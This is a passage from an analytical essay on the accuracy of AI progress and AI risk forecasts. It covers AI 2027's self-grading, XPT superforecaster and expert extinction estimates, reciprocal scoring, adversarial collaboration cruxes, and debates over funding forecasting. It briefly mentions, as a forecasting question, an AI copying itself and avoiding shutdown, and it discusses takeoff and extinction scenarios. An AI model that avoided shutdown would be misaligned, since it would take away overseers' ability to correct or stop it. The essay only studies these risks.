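The MMLU correction helps, but the corrected forecast is still more than six points too low. It is also sensitive to the starting score. If the analyst measures the first-year gains from GPT-3's 2020 score of just under 44%, instead of the record of about 50% when the contest opened, k falls to about 1.8. The corrected forecast is then about 76.5%, and the correction removes less than a third of the error.

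For MATH, the formula gives a score above 100%. An analyst can keep the forecast below 100% by stretching the logarithm of the odds, p / (1 − p), instead of the percentage. This gives about 79% for MMLU and 90% for MATH. The MATH forecast then misses by about 20 points, whereas the crowd's uncorrected forecast missed by less than six.

But k measures everything unusual about one year as well as the forecasters' bias. If Google had released Minerva a day later, k for MATH would have been zero, and the formula would have predicted no further progress just as the record jumped by 43 points.

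A smaller correction, with k set at 1.5, would have worked better, giving forecasts of 75% for MMLU and 71% for MATH, both closer to the results than the originals. But nobody could have derived 1.5 from the first year's results, and Levermore's test shows that moving the 2016 survey's forecasts 1.5 times sooner would have made them less accurate. Multiplying the AI Digest respondents' expected gains for 2025 by 2.5 would also have put four of their five benchmark forecasts above the highest possible score.

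One year of inaccurate forecasts is a better reason to widen the forecast range than to shift it a long way. Hypermind's crowd needed a wider range on MMLU in both years, and the analyst could have widened it without guessing how large the next surprise would be.

### AI 2027 and an error in the other direction

Scoring has also shown that some forecasters expected too much progress. AI 2027 gave numerical predictions for each stage of its scenario. In February 2026, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, its lead author, graded the predictions for 2025 by comparing how fast each measure was moving with how fast it moved in the scenario. AI Futures Project put the overall pace at about 65% of the predicted pace.

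The individual results varied a lot. By mid-2025, the record score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only about a fifth as much as AI 2027 predicted. OpenAI's annualized revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion. Its valuation was $500 billion in October 2025, a level the scenario's leading company had reached in June. METR's 80% time horizon grew at almost exactly the pace of a central path from the project's forecasting model, but at only 66% of the pace on the graph the project originally published, because that graph contained an error.

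The overall figure also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction, which gave 58% to 66%, because they didn't want one subject to dominate. A plain average over all 15 predictions gives 75%, but seven of the 15 are about computing power. Their choice is sensible, though they made it while grading their own work.

Part of the shortfall came from overestimating the starting point. AI 2027 had estimated how much AI was already speeding up software work at AI companies in early 2025, before METR published its trial in which AI slowed experienced programmers down. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project says this estimate was too high, and that its newer estimate for late 2025 is about what it had originally assumed for the start of that year. The low grade on this measure is therefore weaker evidence about the rate of progress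 than it seems.

The grading gave the forecasters a simple way to revise their dates. In their scenario, published in April 2025, AI goes from automating all coding to far surpassing humans during 2027. The start of 2027 was then 21 months away. At 65% of the predicted pace, those 21 months become 32, so this takeoff begins in late 2027 and ends in mid-2029. The forecasters also expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moves the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

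At the time of the grading, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was the early 2030s, so they had not simply adopted those dates. They say their expected dates had moved later over the course of 2025. The scenario's timeline was never everyone's best guess. Lifland says in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that it was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

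They later estimated that the pace was closer to 75%. At that speed, and without the expected slowdown, the takeoff would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028, which is four to seven months earlier than at 65%. One of the graders told the blog Second Thoughts that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario since the grading, and that valuation now looked about on track.

A planner who in February had slowed every forecast to 65% of its pace would have had the same problem as the analyst with the MATH scores, because METR later found that progress at Anthropic had sped up. But the length of tasks AI can complete still lags behind the scenario. On the scenario's central path, AI would complete tasks about three working weeks long with 80% success by the end of 2026. Naam's rough range for this year's models tops out at nine hours. Even starting from nine hours and doubling every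 four months, AI would take another 15 months to reach three weeks.

The right correction also depends on who made the forecast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that forecasters as a whole shouldn't change their views much because of overshooting in 2025, although some individuals should. Someone who expected AI 2027's pace had a reason to predict slower progress, but the median LEAP expert had no such reason, having thought AI would need until 2030 to reach a coding score it reached within weeks.

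Lifland and Kokotajlo guess that even at the end of 2026, with more predictions scored, it will be hard to be highly confident about whether the takeoff will begin in 2027.

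## Whether short-run accuracy shows whose risk estimates to trust

Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction by 2100 in time to use the result, so the XPT's designers hoped that accuracy on short-run questions would show whose long-run estimates deserve more weight.

Readers need a guide like this because the two groups gave very different estimates. The table shows the medians Hadshar reports. Extinction here means a world population below 5,000, and catastrophe means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years.

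| Risk from AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Scott Alexander notes on his blog Astral Codex Ten that survival would provide almost no evidence about who was right. If people are still here in 2100, that will favor the lower estimate by only 1.03 to one.

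Some people already use the tournament's estimates in other work. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* treats them as the "gold standard" for future biological catastrophes, but warns that they may not be correct, given how much the groups disagree. For AI extinction, averaging the experts' and superforecasters' medians gives about 1.7%. Weighting the experts three times as heavily raises this to 2.3%, and weighting the superforecasters three times as heavily lowers it to 1.0%. The choice of whom to trust matters more to someone who would use only one group's figure.

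### No visible link with accuracy

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their long-run risk estimates. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Similarly, in the survey about the laboratory trial, the most accurate forecasters held much the same views on outbreaks as everyone else.

This rules out a strong link between accuracy and views on risk, but a modest one could easily have gone undetected. With 169 people, a correlation must exceed about 0.15 to pass the usual significance test. If the sample for AI extinction was only the 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts in Hadshar's figures, the threshold is about 0.18.

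Noise in the accuracy scores makes a real link look weaker than it is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences in skill rather than luck. A plausible guess for 38 questions is 0.3. At that reliability, a true correlation of 0.25 would show up as about 0.14, and a sample of 169 would detect it less than half the time. The Good Judgment Project's year-to-year correlation of 0.65 is a more generous figure for reliability. At 0.65, the observed correlation would be about 0.20, and the sample would detect it roughly three-quarters of the time.

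Only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, and FRI's summary gives no separate correlation for them. The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, less accurate on climate technology, and more worried about extinction. Good AI forecasters could therefore have been more worried than bad ones without the overall score showing it, because the climate questions would offset the AI questions. An AI-only score would avoid this problem, but it would probably be even less reliable because it would depend on a handful of closely related questions.

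Even if accurate forecasters were clearly less worried, concluding that they are right about 2100 would require assuming that skill at predicting the next three years carries over to the next eighty. Evidence on this is scarce. *Long range subjective probability* uses forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that nobody could fully score until 2022. To give the forecasters a "sporting chance", the researchers chose slow-moving subjects with known causes: whether national borders would change and which countries would be nuclear powers. Even excellent forecasts on those subjects would be little evidence that someone can forecast a technology that doesn't exist yet.

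The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Karger and colleagues suggest this is because people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when an outcome is less likely to embarrass them. That may be true, but someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable would make the same kind of forecasts. The explanation could also apply to people with very low long-run estimates, since they are just as safe from embarrassment.

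Forecasters' general outlook, as well as their knowledge of AI, may affect their risk estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave higher estimates for one risk tended to give higher estimates for others.

### Rewarding people for predicting each other

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-run proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. It proposes reciprocal scoring instead, which the XPT used for all forecasts beyond 2030. Participants had to give their own forecasts and also predict those of the experts and the superforecasters.

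The method assumes that other careful people will reach conclusions near the truth, so the best way to predict their conclusions is to work out the truth yourself. Hadshar cites evidence that people who are good at predicting others' conclusions also make accurate short-range forecasts, but it is unknown whether their long-range forecasts are accurate too.

In the XPT, the participants with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median of 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts gave a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. If reciprocal scores indicate long-range accuracy, the real risk is probably lower than either group's overall median.

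However, reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting a group's opinion even when the group is wrong. The superforecasters' median year for an AI winning Olympiad gold was 2035. If the XPT had used reciprocal scoring for that question, someone who answered 2035 would have got a perfect score for predicting the superforecasters' median, while someone who answered 2025, the correct year, would have scored badly.

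The superforecasters also had an advantage in predicting other people's views, which may have nothing to do with judgment. They were no better than the experts at predicting the experts' views, and did better overall only because they were better at predicting the views of other superforecasters. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

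Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated how worried other people were. If people assume that others think much as they do, anyone whose view is far from typical will lose points for misjudging others' views, even if their own view is correct. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the best-scoring superforecasters weren't just typical members who assumed that everyone agreed with them. Their risk estimates were well below their own group's median. Still, the top fifth of the experts was only five people, and there is no evidence about long-range accuracy, so the link between better scores and lower risk estimates is a weak reason to lower one's own estimate.

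### Searching for questions that would change minds

In April and May 2023, FRI then ran an "adversarial collaboration", in which 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics worked together to find the source of their disagreement. FRI reports that nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all domain experts, whom FRI found through Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the effective altruism community. FRI chose people who disagreed strongly, so their estimates don't represent experts or superforecasters in general.

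Participants forecast the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20% over eight weeks, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so neither lack of effort nor misunderstanding explains why the groups stayed far apart. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

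The participants' main task was to find "cruxes", questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Most sceptics weren't persuaded by theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a real demonstration. The worried group would be reassured if years of progress passed without one.

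FRI calculated that even the answer to this question would shrink the gap between the median pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

A question can be expected to narrow the gap between two people's risk estimates only if they disagree about its answer, as long as the more worried person remains so whatever the answer is. This is because a person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold once they know the answer, weighted by the chance of each answer. Suppose a worried person puts the risk at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 0.12%, and both see a 30% chance that evaluators will find a dangerous ability by 2030. If the evaluators find one, the worried person moves to 34% and the sceptic to 0.3%. If they don't, the two move to 14% and about 0.04%. The gap becomes about 34 percentage points in the first case and about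 14 in the second, so the weighted average is about 20, the same as before.

By this standard, the AI benchmarks were poor questions. Astral Codex Ten quotes the tournament's original report as finding "little or no separation" between superforecasters and experts on the best MATH, MMLU and QuALITY scores for 2030. The groups disagreed much more about how soon AI would get high scores than about whether it would have them by then. The adversarial collaboration also found that progress in many AI capabilities, and AI's near-term economic effects, weren't strong cruxes. The experts' better forecasts for 2024 were therefore about a subject that had little to do with why the two sides disagreed about extinction.

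Some questions did matter to individual participants. For at least half the participants in each group, FRI found a question that was at least 5% to 10% as informative as being told whether the catastrophe would happen. In FRI's example, a person gives the catastrophe a 25% chance and some reassuring event a 20% chance. Their estimate of the catastrophe would fall to about 6% if the event happened and rise to about 30% if it didn't. Learning whether it happened would reduce their expected log loss by about 5%.

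But the two groups mostly cared about different questions. The worried group's best questions were about AI safety research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and power-seeking AI. Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds. That is reasonable if the peers are responding to new evidence, but people who wait for one another may all respond late.

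Rosenberg (2025), in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, describes the project as a study of the limits of adversarial collaboration. The 5% reduction came from the best question that one group of 22 people found in eight weeks, so more informative questions may well exist. FRI has since looked for them by other means. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a method in which experts build simple networks of linked questions about AI risk.

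### The questions due in 2030

One of the XPT questions due in 2030 is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Someone who had trusted both groups equally should favor the experts by nine to one if he affirms it, but the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to one if he doesn't. So the question is likely to be informative only if the answer is yes. Even then, the comparison would depend on one philosopher's opinion and the forecasts of very few AI experts.

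Other questions cover when the first advanced AI becomes publicly known, how much the US spends on computer research and development, what share of people in rich countries are in the labor force, and how much of US GDP comes from software and information services. The economic questions could show whether AI has had much effect outside tests, although many other things affect employment and GDP.

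Accuracy will also depend on questions about global temperature, green hydrogen, carbon capture, wind and solar power, the use of nuclear weapons, and the number of international health emergencies that each cause at least 10,000 deaths. Both groups expected about two such emergencies by 2030.

FRI plans to use the results to test whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold distinctive views on extinction. More questions will make the accuracy scores less noisy, but the comparison will still include at most 169 people. Even with perfectly reliable scores, the test would miss a true correlation of 0.25 about one time in ten, and smaller ones more often.

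### Do the low estimates depend on slow progress?

The superforecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks and also gave low estimates of extinction risk. They may have thought the risk was low because they expected slow progress. Someone who thinks powerful AI is a long way off has little reason to expect it to kill everyone by 2100, and should become more worried when progress turns out to be fast. But the low estimates may instead rest on reasons unrelated to the speed of progress.

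The XPT teams gave both kinds of reason in their written arguments. The benchmark results have weakened the argument that AI needs new breakthroughs. But scores on mathematics tests cannot refute some forecasters' arguments that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, that AI would have little reason to pursue people in remote places, and that humans would defend themselves or refuse to hand over critical systems.

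To try to separate the two, a survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. The table shows the median extinction risk estimated by the 78 superforecasters and just over 20 AI experts who replied.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By 2100, no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
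| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

The superforecasters' estimate for 2100 more than quadruples when they assume AGI arrives, so their doubts about its arrival clearly lowered it. But the experts' estimate also triples, leaving a sixfold difference, so most of the disagreement about 2100 must be about what happens after AGI arrives. The tournament's original report likewise says that the superforecasters did not doubt AI risk mainly because they expected progress to slow.

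The last row makes slow-progress assumptions look more important. With an extra century for something to go wrong, the superforecasters' estimate rises to 3% and the gap between the groups shrinks to a factor of 2.3. AGI arriving in 2030 would leave 70 years before 2100, compared with 30 years if it arrived in 2070. A superforecaster who now expected AGI around 2030 might estimate the risk by 2100 at between 1% and 3%.

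In the adversarial collaboration, both sides expected powerful AI this century. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the worried group gave 88%. They disagreed about how quickly AI would then displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median dates of 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Very bad outcomes included large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction.

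FRI observes that the sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world changes slowly, an assumption that has produced poor forecasts of AI benchmarks. Even if the sceptics are wrong about how fast AI improves, they could be right that institutions, factories and armies will take much longer to change. The worried group started by comparing AI to a more intelligent species, whose arrival has often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. Benchmark scores can't test that comparison or the sceptics' view of how slowly society changes.

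Participants also disagree about how much the pace of progress mattered. Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, recalls in an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten that many of the others suspected recent AI progress was hype. He guesses that about half the disagreement over AI's impact this century came from different views of how powerful it would become. He also noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he dealt with, though he met only a small fraction of them. If his impression is right, the experts' higher risk estimates may not reflect much technical knowledge.

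Forecasters' reactions to GPT-4 were mixed. In May 2023, two months after GPT-4's release, FRI went back to a few XPT participants, and most didn't want to change their forecasts. But on Metaculus, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% in summer 2022 to 15% a year later. Some Metaculus users may have joined or left in between, so the rise doesn't prove that individuals changed their minds.

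A reader who accepts the superforecasters' general judgment but thinks they were wrong about the speed of AI can use the superforecasters' conditional estimates, without deciding which group to trust. If AGI by 2070 now looks nearly certain, those estimates imply an extinction risk of at least 1% by 2100, about four times their estimate without that assumption. The biology surveys are a reason for caution, because forecasters in those surveys barely changed their estimates after AI passed a test they had said would make an epidemic five times as likely.

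## What the record means for judging AI safety strategy by forecasts

People who plan AI safety work disagree about whether to use estimates like these. Some critics think the forecasters with the best general records know too little about AI to be worth consulting. Others care less about accuracy because they doubt that forecasts change what anyone does. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) argues that scoring forecasts exposes errors that would otherwise go unnoticed, and that its forecasts already inform important decisions.

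### Does forecasting skill carry over to AI?

Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027, thinks superforecasters' opinions should have almost no effect on anyone else's view of AI. He would defer to people with a good record on the specific subject, or people in a field like mathematics, where mistakes are easy to catch. He would also defer to people whose arguments keep holding up, or who are honest and far more intelligent than he is. He thinks superforecasters meet none of these conditions. They underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, and the few he has talked to about AI mostly relied on base rates, such as how rarely new technologies have threatened extinction. Larsen thinks those are the wrong base rates because he sees AI as more like a new species than a new technology.

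The scored forecasts support Larsen on benchmarks, but the evidence on AI's practical effects is more mixed. He doubts that superforecasters would have predicted those effects well, though he says he knows of no systematic forecasts that would settle the question. In one test, the laboratory trial, the superforecasters' predictions came closest to the result. People who share Larsen's outlook can also overestimate progress, as when AI 2027 predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred.

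One reader objected that a forecast of AI risk depends on regulation, business adoption and technical progress, and that nobody has a proven record in all three. If so, everyone should be less confident, including people who have thought hard about AI. This is a good reason not to replace superforecasters' estimates with one's own, but it isn't much of a reason to trust theirs. The reader also called Larsen's argument partly circular, because he uses his own views about AI to judge how well superforecasters reason about it. Larsen agreed that he does this and said that judging people by their arguments is legitimate. That is true, but it won't persuade anyone who finds the superforecasters' arguments better than his.

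A former Metaculus employee who often asked professional forecasters about AI risk recalls that many had barely heard the main arguments and weren't curious about them. This is one person's impression, and participants in the XPT did have to debate the arguments for months.

### The dispute over funding

Marcus Abramovitch was the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold for about a year, so he would gain status if people valued forecasting more. But he argues in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026) that donors in the effective altruism movement have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting without tangible results. He can't point to a decision that was demonstrably better because of a forecast, though he can point to results in other causes, such as hundreds of millions of hens that no longer live in cages and about 200,000 lives saved by a malaria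 charity.

Abramovitch argues that forecasting enthusiasts, like cryptocurrency enthusiasts, start with a tool and then look for a problem it might solve. If forecasts were useful, he would expect donors to pay teams to answer important questions, but most of the money has gone to platforms and software. He suspects that donors keep paying because forecasting is fun and has become part of their culture.

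Abramovitch's total is rough. A representative of the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, replied that it had never received the millions he attributed to it, and Abramovitch agreed to correct the post. The representative agreed with much of Abramovitch's other criticism and thought funders had put too much into platforms and research. But he said the centre's paid work for AI companies and a UK minister's team showed that forecasts can improve decisions when they are designed around a specific decision that has to be made.

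Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, replied that the institute has informed AI companies' rules for handling more capable models and has advised senior US national security officials. Most of the details are confidential. He thinks critics should compare FRI with think tanks and with organisations that publish data for general use, whose benefits are also spread thinly and hard to measure.

Rosenberg's clearest public example is about benchmarks. The XPT's participants expected AI to max out most existing tests within a few years, and didn't think the scores mattered much to their disagreements about AI's impact. He says these views helped inspire Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, to invite proposals for better tests. The forecasts were useful even though they underestimated the speed of progress, because the funder only needed to know that the old tests would soon be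 too easy. However, Open Philanthropy has funded FRI's work, so the example doesn't show that a decision-maker without that connection would listen.

Abramovitch answered that people who work in forecasting should assume they overrate its usefulness. He suggested that FRI estimate how much each decision was worth and how much its forecasts raised the chance of that decision. For example, raising the chance of a decision worth $500 million by two percentage points would be worth $10 million. Rosenberg says FRI has shown its funders the confidential cases so they can judge the impact. That may be enough for the funders, but nobody else can check whether the advice changed anything or was any good.

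Another reader worried that the advice had made things worse, because if superforecasters are too relaxed about extinction, companies that listen to them may adopt weaker rules. Rosenberg replied that FRI's work with companies has mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and domain experts largely agree. But both groups can still be wrong, as they were in the first biology survey, when they expected AI to match the top virologists years later than it did.

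Rosenberg concedes that he has been "underwhelmed" by how well experts and superforecasters predict AI capabilities. He also thinks FRI would be more useful if it could identify people worth trusting, which it is trying to do through LEAP. But without scoring, he could not have known that the forecasts were disappointing. This is the best argument for FRI's approach, though it doesn't really answer Abramovitch, who could accept all of it and still ask which decisions had improved.

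### Four uses of a forecast

The two sides are often talking about different kinds of forecast. A safety strategist might want to know when AI will gain some ability, what will happen if it does, whether a policy would help, or how likely a catastrophe is. Some of these kinds of forecast have been scored much more than others.

| Use | Example | Has anyone scored it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When a capability will arrive | AI matches a top team of virologists | Yes, often; most forecasts were too late |
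| What follows if it does | How much AI helps beginners in a laboratory | A few times, with errors in both directions |
| Whether a policy would help | Epidemic risk with and without screening of DNA orders | No |
| How likely catastrophe is | Human extinction by 2100 | No |

The scores on consequences measure how well people predicted certain effects of AI, such as company revenue, but they don't test forecasts of harm from AI.

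FRI concentrates particularly on policy forecasts, and Sarma and colleagues also want more of them. They point out that knowing an event has a 20% chance doesn't help an official who needs to know whether a particular action would change that chance. But policy forecasts are very hard to score. If governments require DNA makers to screen their orders, for example, nobody will see what would have happened without the requirement.

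A conditional forecast can also be accurate and still mislead someone choosing a policy. Suppose screening always halves the risk of an epidemic, but governments usually introduce it only when alarmed. In four years out of five, the risk without screening is 0.2%, and there is a 10% chance that governments require screening. In the fifth year, the risk without screening is 2%, and there is an 80% chance that they require it. The average risk is about 0.7% in years with screening and 0.3% in years without it. A perfect forecaster would therefore report more than twice the risk in years with screening, even though screening halves the risk.

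Williams and colleagues reduced this problem in their influenza scenario by fixing the level of danger before asking about safeguards. The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% is therefore easier to interpret as the effect of the safeguards. But it reflects a package of measures that included keeping models' inner workings private, preventing users from getting around restrictions, and screening DNA orders. An official who could adopt only one of these couldn't use the figure to choose between them.

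Researchers could score small parts of a policy forecast. For example, forecasters could predict what share of suspicious test orders DNA makers would catch under a new rule, and an inspector could then place the orders. The results would show whether forecasters understand how the policy works, though not how it affects epidemics.

### How an error about dates becomes an error about risk

The biology estimates show how much damage a bad date can do. The median expert in the first survey put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on a written test. Let q be the chance that AI passes in time to matter, and treat 0.3% as the risk if it doesn't. Then

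overall risk = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × 0.3%

Suppose a forecaster who thinks AI is unlikely to pass the test before 2030 gives it a 10% chance. Their overall risk estimate is then (10% × 1.5%) + (90% × 0.3%) = 0.42%. Once AI has passed, their own estimate for that case is 1.5%. Even if every judgment about biology was right, the forecaster understated the risk by a factor of about 3.6 just by getting the date wrong.

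The survey defines an epidemic as one that kills more than 100,000 people, so an annual risk of 0.42% means at least 420 expected deaths a year, and 1.5% means at least 1,500. A safety measure that looks too expensive at 0.42% could easily be worth paying for at 1.5%.

| Chance given to a pass | Overall risk beforehand | Increase once AI passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.31% | 4.8 times |
| 10% | 0.42% | 3.6 times |
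| 25% | 0.60% | 2.5 times |
| 50% | 0.90% | 1.7 times |

The experts' overall estimate of 0.3% already included the chance that AI would pass. On that reading, the risk rises by a factor of five once AI passes, so 3.6 is the more cautious figure.

Only part of the increase is due to poor forecasting. Events given a 10% chance do sometimes happen, and the estimate should rise when they do. If a well-informed forecaster would have given the pass a 50% chance, the right estimate beforehand was 0.90%, and the forecaster who said 0.42% was too low by a factor of about two. The rest of the increase comes from learning the result, which nobody could have been sure of beforehand. In either case, a policymaker who set a budget using 0.42% would now be spending too little.

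### Planning by conditions instead of dates

A planner might avoid the problem by not relying on dates. Governments could plan to require DNA screening once AI matches a top team of virologists. If the forecasters are right that reaching this level raises the risk to 1.5%, it doesn't matter that they expected it to happen after 2030.

The second biology survey is a rough test of this idea. If the earlier conditional estimate still held once AI had passed, Parry and colleagues should have found a median near 1.5%. They found about 0.3%, even with a broader definition of an outbreak.

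Part of the difference may arise because different people answered the two surveys. Respondents to the later survey disagreed so widely that the median depends a good deal on who took part. If the experts in the first survey disagreed as widely, the medians of two groups this size would differ fivefold by chance about one time in ten. A larger share of superforecasters probably isn't the reason, because the generalists in the first survey largely agreed with the experts.

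Forecasters may also have changed their minds about what the test meant. They may have expected an AI that could outscore top virologists to be very dangerous, then doubted it after months in which nothing seemed to happen. The laboratory trial suggests that this doubt was partly justified. If so, the 1.5% was never a good guide to what a pass would mean, and a government that had promised to act on it would have been responding to a number the forecasters themselves no longer believed.

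*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* notes that tests of AI's abilities don't show how much the overall risk of an attack would rise, and builds a simple model to estimate the increase from historical cases, expert judgment and base rates. One scenario requires AI to cause a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza. It also requires significant results in a study of operational risk. Conditions like these are much closer to the feared outcome than a written test is, but they are slower and more expensive to check.

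FRI could test whether forecasters stick to their conditional forecasts once the condition is met. Parry and colleagues' respondents put the outbreak risk at 0.7% if 25% of people with AI succeeded in a future laboratory trial, and at 1.3% if 50% did. If someone repeats the trial and 25% succeed, FRI can ask the same respondents again and see whether their median is near 0.7%. This would cost little compared with the trial and would show whether planners can rely on such forecasts.

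### When a falling risk estimate isn't good news

Strategists who use forecasts as feedback look at how an estimate changes as well as at its level. If a panel's estimate of catastrophe falls after several years of safety work, the work seems to have helped. But the estimate combines a view of how fast AI will advance with a view of how dangerous it will be. Leaving aside catastrophes caused by weaker systems,

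risk by 2050 = chance of AGI by 2050 × chance of catastrophe if it arrives

The table uses made-up numbers to show how the combined figure can mislead.

| | Chance of AGI by 2050 | Chance of catastrophe if it arrives | Risk by 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 80% | 5% | 4.0% |
| Panel expects slower progress | 60% | 5% | 3.0% |
| Safety work succeeds while AI speeds up | 95% | 4% | 3.8% |

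The second row has a lower figure in the last column only because the panel became more doubtful about AI progress. If the panel is underestimating progress, as forecasters usually have, the risk hasn't fallen at all. A funder who sees only that column would still think the second row showed the more successful strategy. In the third row, safety work cut the danger from AGI by a fifth, but faster progress hides most of the gain. The superforecasters' estimates in the XPT also mixed judgments about when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it would be. Their median estimate of extinction risk more than quadrupled when they had to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070.

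The simplest fix is to ask for the two probabilities separately and judge safety work by the second, the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives. But forecasters who expect AGI sooner may also expect less time to prepare for it, so their estimate of that chance could rise even if every safety project had gone well.

Forecasts of slow progress also favor strategies that need a lot of time. In 2022, the superforecasters' median forecast was that AI would be able to win Olympiad gold in 13 years, and the experts' median was eight years, but it took only three. A planner who wanted something ready before then might have thought a training programme for new researchers was a better investment than a quick technical fix, but the programme would have produced few researchers in time.

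Forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict. Sarma and colleagues note that predictions of rapid progress can attract money and talent to AI, or persuade regulators to act. If a high risk estimate leads governments to prevent a disaster, the estimate may look alarmist afterwards, and a strategist reviewing the record would be tempted to stop listening to the forecasters whose warning helped prevent the disaster.

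### More short questions and a trend line

Sarma and colleagues propose frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. Organisers would compare machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets, and use the results to decide whose long-range forecasts deserve more weight. They would also standardise the questions, because a change in wording can move the median forecast by decades.

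This would probably help with dates, because more questions would show sooner whether one group is consistently better. It would help much less with risk. Sarma and colleagues warn that someone can be well calibrated on short, precise questions but poorly calibrated on long, vague ones, and they call turning short-run scores into weights for long-run forecasts an unsolved problem. In the XPT, forecasters' accuracy had no visible link with their views on extinction.

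They also read too much into Steinhardt's contest. They say machine learning researchers had improved by its second year while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. But that comparison rests on only two resolved questions, and Hypermind's forecasters weren't chosen as superforecasters.

The tournaments may also be too slow. A two-year question asked at the end of 2026 resolves at the end of 2028, and organisers would need many such questions before they could rank forecasters. Sarma and colleagues admit that if the shortest AGI timelines are right, most of the research they recommend will come too late to matter.

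Planners could put a trend line beside every panel median almost immediately. Trends would have improved several of the forecasts, but not all, and a trend's prediction can depend heavily on which years it covers. It would be sensible to show at least two trends and ask the panel to explain any large gap between them and its median. Forecasters who expect progress to slow should be able to name the cause.

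Extending a trend line seems safer than multiplying the panel's forecast by last year's error, which can produce impossible scores. But a trend line is useful only for quantities with a history. There is no past series of AI catastrophes to extend, and no trend can show what a new law would do.

### Plans triggered by measured capabilities

Sarma and colleagues also recommend that governments decide in advance which events should make them reconsider their plans. They suggest, for example, that officials drop their longer-timeline assumptions once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or once AI systems do more than half of AI research. Officials can check for these events by measuring what AI can do now, so a panel's bias towards predicting slow progress does less harm.

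But they warn against "trip wires" that would set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and maxed out tests that were meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. People argue about what each milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances that planners can't foresee. For example, a rule that treated a pass on the virology test as proof that beginners could make viruses would have triggered a response to an ability that the laboratory trial then did not find.

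But if a milestone only starts a discussion, officials can explain it away, as people may have done with the virology test. A reasonable compromise is to fix when the review happens and who must carry it out, but leave the response open. For example, a pass could require a health agency to fund a laboratory trial within six months, so that it has evidence about practical ability and not just a test score to argue about.

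How early a government should act also depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues think security measures should take effect when a dangerous ability first appears in testing, before any company sells it. Governments can wait for evidence of job losses before helping displaced workers, but they need years to set up the benefits and retraining this help would rely on. Forecasts of dates matter least for measures that are useful on almost any timeline, such as hiring people who can evaluate AI systems. These measures still cost money, though, and people can use a vague chance of catastrophe to justify almost any precaution.

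### What METR's pilot survey found

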